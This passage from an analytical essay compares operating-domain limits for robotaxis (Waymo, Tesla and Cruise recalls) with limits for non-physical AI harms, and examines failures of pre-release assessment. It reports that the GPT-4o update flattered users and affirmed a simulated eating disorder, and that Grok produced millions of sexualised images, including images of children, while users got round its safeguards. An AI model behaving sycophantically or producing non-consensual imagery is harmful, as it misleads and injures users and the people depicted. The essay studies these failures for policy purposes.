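The spring entries come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, which a list of scheduled closures could have included. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard.

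The second cause is hard to find by analysing one hazard at a time. A car can have a sensible rule for closed lanes and another for obstacles, and still make a mistake when it has to choose between them. An analyst could have correctly listed "car enters roadworks" as a hazard without finding that this choice could cause it.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 cars that could then drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

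This second limit drew on experience with the hazard. Waymo had at least 13 examples to study and had designed a fix for the causes it had found. Even so, its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The company had extended freeway service to Austin in September.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the autumn figures from the second freeway recall, 26E086. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three of those entries came three days after Waymo changed its scope to reduce its cars' exposure to closures.

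News reports disagree about when three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the date as 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which fits the three entries of 9 November in the recall. If KQED is right, the cars entered the closure after the narrower limit took effect.

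The DMV issued the order under its power to act against an "imminent hazard", a power that California's April rules had strengthened. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The agency also cited a car that tried to pass highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company still had no final fix. For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, though Waymo says it is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The published terms don't include the number of closures a car must handle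 correctly or a limit on mistakes.

It's hard to tell how much the June software helped. The filings list 13 entries in roughly the first six months of public freeway service and 11 in the four and a half months after service resumed. But the fleet had grown, and the lists may not be complete. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of closures the cars encountered in each period. Entries also came in groups, with seven cars on one day in May, so 13 entries are much less informative than 13 independent failures.

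### Drawing the line where the car can see it

A ban on closed lanes works only if the car can detect that a lane is closed. If the software misreads the cones, it doesn't detect that the car has entered a closed lane, so the violation doesn't trigger a stop. The same misreading then causes both the hazard and the failure of the runtime monitor. A ban on all freeways is much cruder, but the car can follow it using a map and its position.

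The safer limit also rules out thousands of freeway miles with no roadworks. Waymo could try a middle option, such as avoiding freeways with planned closures or using freeways only at hours when crews seldom work. Its cars could still encounter an emergency closure under either limit. How much margin a limit needs around the hazard depends on how reliable the closure data are, which is why the list's coverage mattered so much in the invented closed-lane example.

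Waymo had the same difficulty with floods. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in anyway. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

Waymo narrowed its limits the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes new weather controls and map changes meant to keep the cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board approved a recall of 3,791 cars while engineers kept working on a permanent fix.

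The limit still failed a month later, on 20 May, when another empty car drove into floodwater in Atlanta and got stuck. EVWire reported that Waymo said the water had risen faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts. A limit triggered by weather alerts cannot take effect before the alerts are issued. Waymo then stopped service in whole cities, six of them by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

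For both floods and freeway closures, Waymo first excluded the conditions it thought most dangerous, then excluded a much larger area when that proved too narrow. A cautious operator could instead close the whole city or freeway network after the first serious failure, and reopen parts of it once tests had shown that the narrower limit worked. It would provide fewer trips, but expose fewer people to an untested limit.

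### When the company changes the software instead

Waymo responded differently when its cars began passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then misclassified themselves as blocking it. They drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

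The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's monitoring detected it, but engineers identified the behaviour behind it only in October, while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall remedy changed only the software and added no restrictions on where or when the cars could drive.

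School buses run on known routes at known times, so while it tested the correction, Waymo could have set a temporary limit, such as keeping its cars off those streets during school runs. This would have inconvenienced passengers, but it wouldn't have depended on the software recognising what a bus was about to do.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If the inquiry confirms this, the case for a temporary limit will look much stronger. A software correction and a domain limit can fail for different reasons, so using both gives some protection if the correction doesn't work.

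Waymo also changed only the software after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November and filed a recall on the same day as the second freeway recall. A limit on place or time would have been hard to write because police can direct traffic at almost any junction.

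The same is true of fires, crashes and other emergencies. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", the kind of design weakness that ISO 21448 covers. It also said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

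The letter demanded meetings and solutions but didn't set an operating-domain limit. A company can keep its cars away from an emergency once someone reports it, but a car that arrives before then has to cope by itself. For hazards like this, a company can either show that its cars can handle them or not run a driverless service in the city. NHTSA has begun developing national standards for automated driving performance, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

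### Two earlier failures

Waymo tried to enforce its limits, whereas Tesla left much of the enforcement to drivers. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so a human must supervise it continuously. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car also let them use it on roads with crossing traffic.

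The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, recommended in September 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB said in 2020 that the other five had replied but Tesla had not. In March 2019 a second Tesla driver died in Florida in a very similar crash, again with Autopilot on and a lorry crossing the road.

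Tesla told the NTSB that operating limits didn't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is suitable. But General Motors was already selling Super Cruise, which worked only on highways the company had mapped. This weakens Tesla's argument because it shows that carmakers had a practical way to enforce a limit.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy added warnings and driver checks but didn't confine the system to the roads it was meant for. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the remedy, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

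The Cruise crash of October 2023 involved a different weakness. The software failed to detect that the crash had made its planned fallback dangerous. It misclassified the initial impact as a side collision and began to pull over, as a car often should to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged the pedestrian who was trapped underneath.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after some collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate was lower. A test-track experiment with a dummy under the car would have been far quicker. The crash is therefore good evidence for analysing fallbacks before deployment, although Cruise looked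 closely at this one only after an accident.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The company has since lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Operating experience can't improve a limit if the operator hides what happened. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to federal investigators, and later admitted submitting a false report.

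### Did advance assessment fail?

Supporters of limits set before incidents can point out that the freeway hazard was a familiar one, since California's rules specifically mention construction zones. Waymo could have kept its cars off freeways with planned roadworks until tests showed that they responded correctly to ramp signs and cones. This would have reduced the risk to road workers while the company improved its software.

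People who prefer to learn from operation can reply that Waymo assessed the service beforehand and still missed how its cars would fail. It learned about the conflict between closed lanes and other hazards because the cars met real roadworks. The company knew of no injuries or collisions in the 11 autumn entries. On this view, Waymo found a serious weakness while running a large service and withdrew before anyone was hurt.

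Both arguments have some merit, but the events after June suggest that neither method is enough alone. The first assessment failed to rule out a foreseeable hazard, and so did the second, even though the company had studied real failures by then. Waymo needed better evidence that the safeguard worked, both before and after the incident. It could have staged several hundred closures with misplaced cones, missing signs and obstacles in the next lane, then required a specified success rate before reopening.

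Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. By the formula behind the $3/n$ rule, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. This assumes the entries are independent, and three cars driving into the same closure aren't. The true risk may be far lower, but these figures are too weak to justify sending a car towards a road crew.

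### Why a good average isn't enough

Potter reports company figures showing that Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

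These figures are a strong argument against banning Waymo from every street because it fails in one condition, but they can't justify letting it drive in that condition. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways.

Adding freeways to the comparison wouldn't solve the problem, because a rare condition has little effect on an average. Suppose that human drivers have $h$ injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has only $0.2h$ in ordinary traffic. For ten miles in every million, the robotaxi is in a closed lane, where its crash rate per mile is 1,000 times the human average. Its overall rate is

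$$0.2h \times (1-10^{-5}) + 1000h \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.21h$$

The robotaxi would still have 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Keeping it out of closed lanes would raise that figure only to 80%, but it would remove a severe danger to the people working there. These two benefits would also go to different people, since road workers gain little from safer driving at city junctions.

An average is more useful for judging the harm a limit might cause. If Waymo stops using freeways, some passengers will travel in human-driven cars, and others will take longer trips on city streets with more junctions and pedestrians. A freeway ban could therefore protect road crews and still cause more crashes elsewhere. The DMV would have to compare those effects with the risk at closures. A narrow limit that worked would be better than a total ban.

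For that decision, Waymo and the DMV need to know how many closures a car wrongly enters per thousand it encounters, how often those entries lead to harm, and how human drivers perform at the same closures. In December 2025, before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered a similar comparison with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

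## Whether non-physical harm can be foreseen, counted and stopped

After its cars entered closed lanes, Waymo could tell regulators how many had gone in, where and on what day. Companies whose systems act through words and decisions can seldom report incidents in such detail. The harm may appear months later, and its cause may be hard to establish. Outsiders often don't know how many people a system has affected, and switching it off can hurt users who depend on it. The size of these four differences largely determines whether operating-domain limits for vehicles can also work for chatbots.

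### Harm that appears late

In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the system's alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and left officers less time for emergency calls. Officers reached callers later and were less likely to arrest anyone. Callers had no reason to suspect that ShotSpotter had contributed to the delay, and the evaluation that found these effects came out in 2024.

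Late harm builds up before anyone sees it. If a system sets $r$ harms in motion each day, and each takes $L$ days to show, the number already under way when the first one appears is

$$B = r \times L$$

Suppose that each day a chatbot gives one user medical advice that seriously harms them 180 days later. When the first case comes to light, about 180 more users have already received such advice, and switching the chatbot off won't prevent the harm to them. For a car that drives into a closed lane, the delay $L$ before harm is a few seconds.

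A developer can detect harm sooner by measuring an early sign of it. After a few months, Chicago could have compared response times in districts with and without the microphones. But the developer has to choose the right sign, and OpenAI chose a wrong one in April 2025.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT supplied them, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts from a Bloomberg report.

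The update had been through several checks:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some experts thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
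| A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, its written principles for the model discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The testers who were uneasy talked mainly about tone and style. OpenAI chose to go by the favourable numbers rather than these testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

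A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because people tend to like flattery and more users would have produced the same favourable result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training, so a similar signal had helped to cause the fault and then failed to reveal it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Robotaxi companies don't have this difficulty, since passengers don't give good ratings to rides that end in a crash.

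In a related criticism, the European Commission has taken the preliminary view that TikTok did not adequately assess how its feed could draw people into repeated videos about sadness or body image, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The feed treats viewing time as a sign of interest, so someone whom the videos are harming may appear to be enjoying them.

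The GPT-4o episode doesn't fully support either side of the argument about limits. By the standard of the hospital studies, staff had named sycophancy as a failure in advance, but nobody had set a test for it. The update passed the A/B test, which was a small stage of deployment, but wider use quickly exposed the problem. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

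OpenAI then changed its release process. It added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes. It also said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was staff judgment and the A/B test looked good. It didn't say how much unease among testers would be enough to block one.

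### Who or what caused it

Even OpenAI could not trace the fault to one change. It believed that several changes had caused it in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone. An outsider trying to link a conversation to a later breakdown has far less evidence, and the person may already have been unwell or may have turned to the chatbot for that reason.

Here is an invented example of the statistical difficulty. In a normal year, 100 people in every million have a mental health crisis, and using a chatbot raises that rate by 10%. If a researcher compares a million users with a million similar non-users, the expected counts are 110 and 100. If the chatbot had no effect, a gap at least that large in that direction would still arise about one time in four. With 100 million people in each group, the expected counts would be 11,000 and 10,000, and chance could not plausibly explain the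 difference.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a study of that size is conceivable. An A/B test would also assign people at random, which removes the worry that unwell people may be more likely to choose the chatbot. But the company would need to know what happened to its users afterwards, which thumbs-up data doesn't show.

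Courts may have to address whether chatbots cause harm before researchers do. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups. The claim that OpenAI misrepresented its product may be easier to prove than a claim that the chatbot caused a particular death.

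Sometimes it isn't clear whose intentions to examine. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. In 48 of them, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or had built one to do harm. This matters for setting a limit because a safeguard on an ordinary system would stop people who misuse it but not people who build their own.

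### Counting Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress real women and children. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times).

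Outsiders could count these images because Grok posted them publicly. The Times had AI models sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000. Its table, in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million. The group's estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children.

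Both estimates depend on how "sexualised" is defined. The Center's definition included images of people in swimwear or underwear and did not depend on whether the person had agreed. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the sample supports.

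The OECD monitor lists all of this as one incident. Anyone who judged the risk of image generators by counting database entries would give the Grok incident the same weight as a single wrongful arrest. Hoffmann also points out that harms such as students' overreliance on AI rarely happen as separate events, so they may never get an entry.

Nobody outside the company could make a similar estimate for Grok's own app and website, where people generate images in private and where X's first restrictions did not apply. A limit that depends on outsiders noticing harm will therefore work best for the most public part of a system.

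### What X had to assess beforehand

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to society. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains that platforms must make a separate assessment before deploying a new function that could significantly change those risks. This legal duty to assess risks before an incident also covers functions that legislators hadn't imagined, such as Grok's undressing function, which, DW notes, did not exist when the law entered into force in 2022.

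On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had met that duty for Grok, including whether it had submitted a risk report before deployment. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised". The press release in Advanced Television (2026) adds that opening a case does not prejudge its outcome.

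The outcome was still pending on 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle. She found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a dangerous function out of an assessment by calling it a separate product. X's only DSA fine so far, of €120 million, came before the Grok case and concerned other matters, including its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court.

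Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* sets out the states' claims and the defence. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom is now deciding whether X met its duties over illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

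| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in nine days | Counted from public posts |
| Between 1.8 and 3 million images were sexualised | Two estimates with different definitions |
| X's annual risk reports left out Grok | Vergnolle's finding from the reports |
| X broke the DSA | Under investigation |
| X failed in its British duties over illegal content | Ofcom is deciding |
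| The companies chose weak safeguards and misled consumers | Alleged by the states; Grok's developer says it acted promptly |

X could have set a sensible limit before deployment. Even an assessor who did not predict a fourteenfold surge could have concluded that Grok should not undress strangers. MediaLaws calls non-consensual pornographic imagery a well-documented risk of generative AI. In October 2025, two months before the flood of images, Hoffmann wrote that the AI Incident Database already held dozens of cases involving intimate deepfakes. Other developers had built safeguards. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, though people can get round the blocks.

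Enforcing the limit has been harder than stating it. X restricted the tool to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In February, Reuters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website in June.

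On 2 December the EU began banning AI systems that make such images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* says the ban also covers general image generators that lack "reasonable safety measures". The ban can therefore reach standalone apps, which may fall outside the DSA, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. Köver reports that national authorities will enforce it, and that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce the DSA. One advantage of the ban over a duty to assess risk is that a company can't comply by writing a report that rates the risk as low.

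### When stopping also hurts

X could have switched off Grok's image editing on the first day with little harm to anyone. Other systems are harder to stop without causing harm. NarxCare, a tool that American doctors use, scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Its makers say the score should only inform a doctor's decision, but many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that frightened doctors now rely heavily on the scores, and that patients with chronic pain have trouble getting medicine they need. Refusing a prescription can leave a patient in pain, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

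Withdrawing a chatbot can also upset people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Their complaints are better evidence of attachment than of injury. Still, a company planning to shut down a companion chatbot should assume that some of its users are lonely or unwell.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a car pulling onto the hard shoulder is a return to a previous version. In April OpenAI had a previous version ready but took about 24 hours to restore it, because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A quicker change to the model's instructions reduced the danger while engineers prepared the rollback, much as a car's degraded mode does before a full stop. A rollback works only if the old version is safe and people haven't had long to get used to the new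 one. For a user in crisis, handing the conversation over to a person would be safer, but someone has to be available at that hour.

### Limits on age and therapy

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap gradually. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to children's suicides.

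The company could have identified this hazard before launch, since people were confiding in a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s. It could not have estimated how often teenagers would be harmed, and the rate can't be calculated from the lawsuits. Barring minors earlier would therefore have had to be a precaution, with adults using the product first and minors admitted once there was evidence that it was safe for them. Drug developers usually work in that order. Teenagers who found the chats helpful would have lost access to them, and nobody knows how many there were.

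An age limit also needs a way to tell how old someone is. Ofcom found that some X users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography, and X has since changed its systems. A chatbot company that relies on users to type in their date of birth cannot tell whether they meet its age limit.

Some states have restricted the task instead of the user. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support. Nevada had passed a similar law in June. Legislators could have set this limit without any incident, because they could extend to AI the licensing requirement that already applied to human therapists.

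A ban on selling AI therapy doesn't cover people who use a general chatbot as a therapist. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. Those conversations need limits on how the model behaves, such as a rule against encouraging delusions, and the April update shows that a company must test for such behaviour directly.

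### What a reviewer can see in the design

Hoffmann sorts AI harm into six mechanisms. Her cases suggest what a reviewer could learn before release and what depends on how the system is used, though she doesn't rank the mechanisms by how easy they are to foresee.

| Mechanism | One of her cases | Knowable before release | Dependent on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that undress people in photographs | The purpose | How many people use them |
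| Misuse | Celebrity voices cloned to spread hate | Whether the system can do it | Who tries, and how often |
| Attack | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards | Weakness to known methods | New methods |
| AI failure | Wrong allocations of home care | Errors on known cases | Cases unlike the tests |
| Failure of human oversight | Cancelled British visas | Whether reviewers catch planted errors | Workload, habit and fear of blame |
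| Integration harm | ShotSpotter in Chicago | Likely effects on nearby work | How the organisation adapts |

AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. Tests can find at least some failures of this kind, which is mildly encouraging for people who want limits set in advance. Because the database relies on journalists, Hoffmann expects it to under-represent less visible harms like Chicago's. A review of the model alone would also miss those harms. She recommends assessing each use separately and consulting the people it will affect.

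Hoffmann also argues that risk has so far had little to do with a model's capability, since many of her cases involve simple systems built for one job. She supports this with examples and doesn't measure a correlation, but the examples are enough to show that a capability threshold would not have helped the callers in Chicago.

### Money, permissions and decisions

Supporters of operating-domain limits for software can reply that "non-physical" covers very different kinds of harm, some of which are easier to count and undo than a broken leg. CSET's framework for classifying AI harm separates financial loss, harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of privacy or rights.

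| What the system affects | Can the operator count it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, in the accounts | Often, if the recipient still has it |
| Access to data | Yes, in the logs | Future access only; copies remain |
| Official decisions | Yes, if the agency keeps records | The decision, but not the months lost |
| Images | Yes on its own service, but not copies elsewhere | Rarely, once people have shared them |
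| Beliefs and mental health | Only indirectly | Slowly, if at all |

The caps and permissions described earlier for trading firms and the bank's agent are a reasonable model for the first two. Limits suit official decisions better than the record of those decisions suggests. In the British visa case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English test for someone else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. The company declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, which they did for more than half the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deporting people.

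The company could have stopped this by counting how many candidates the software flagged. Suppose the company had expected 5% of candidates to cheat and had paused the software whenever it flagged 15 or more in a batch of 100. If the software were accurate and the expectation right, fewer than one batch in 4,000 would trigger a pause by chance. Software that flags 97% of candidates would almost certainly trigger one on the first batch. The company could have set this limit without a record of past incidents or any understanding of how the software recognised voices.

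The same approach would have helped in Arkansas, where an algorithm decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy gave wrong results for more than 19% of them. Many people lost hours although their health hadn't changed, and the state found the errors only when a lawsuit forced it to inspect the software. Before using the algorithm, the state could have run the previous year's cases through it and had a person examine every large cut.

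Unlike conversations, decisions like these also have a safe stop, which is to leave things as they are while someone checks. Arkansas could have kept paying for last year's hours of care, and Britain could have left visas in force. This protects only people who already have a benefit or visa. A disabled person applying for care for the first time gets no hours until the check is finished, so the agency needs to give new applicants a temporary allowance or set a deadline for the human review.
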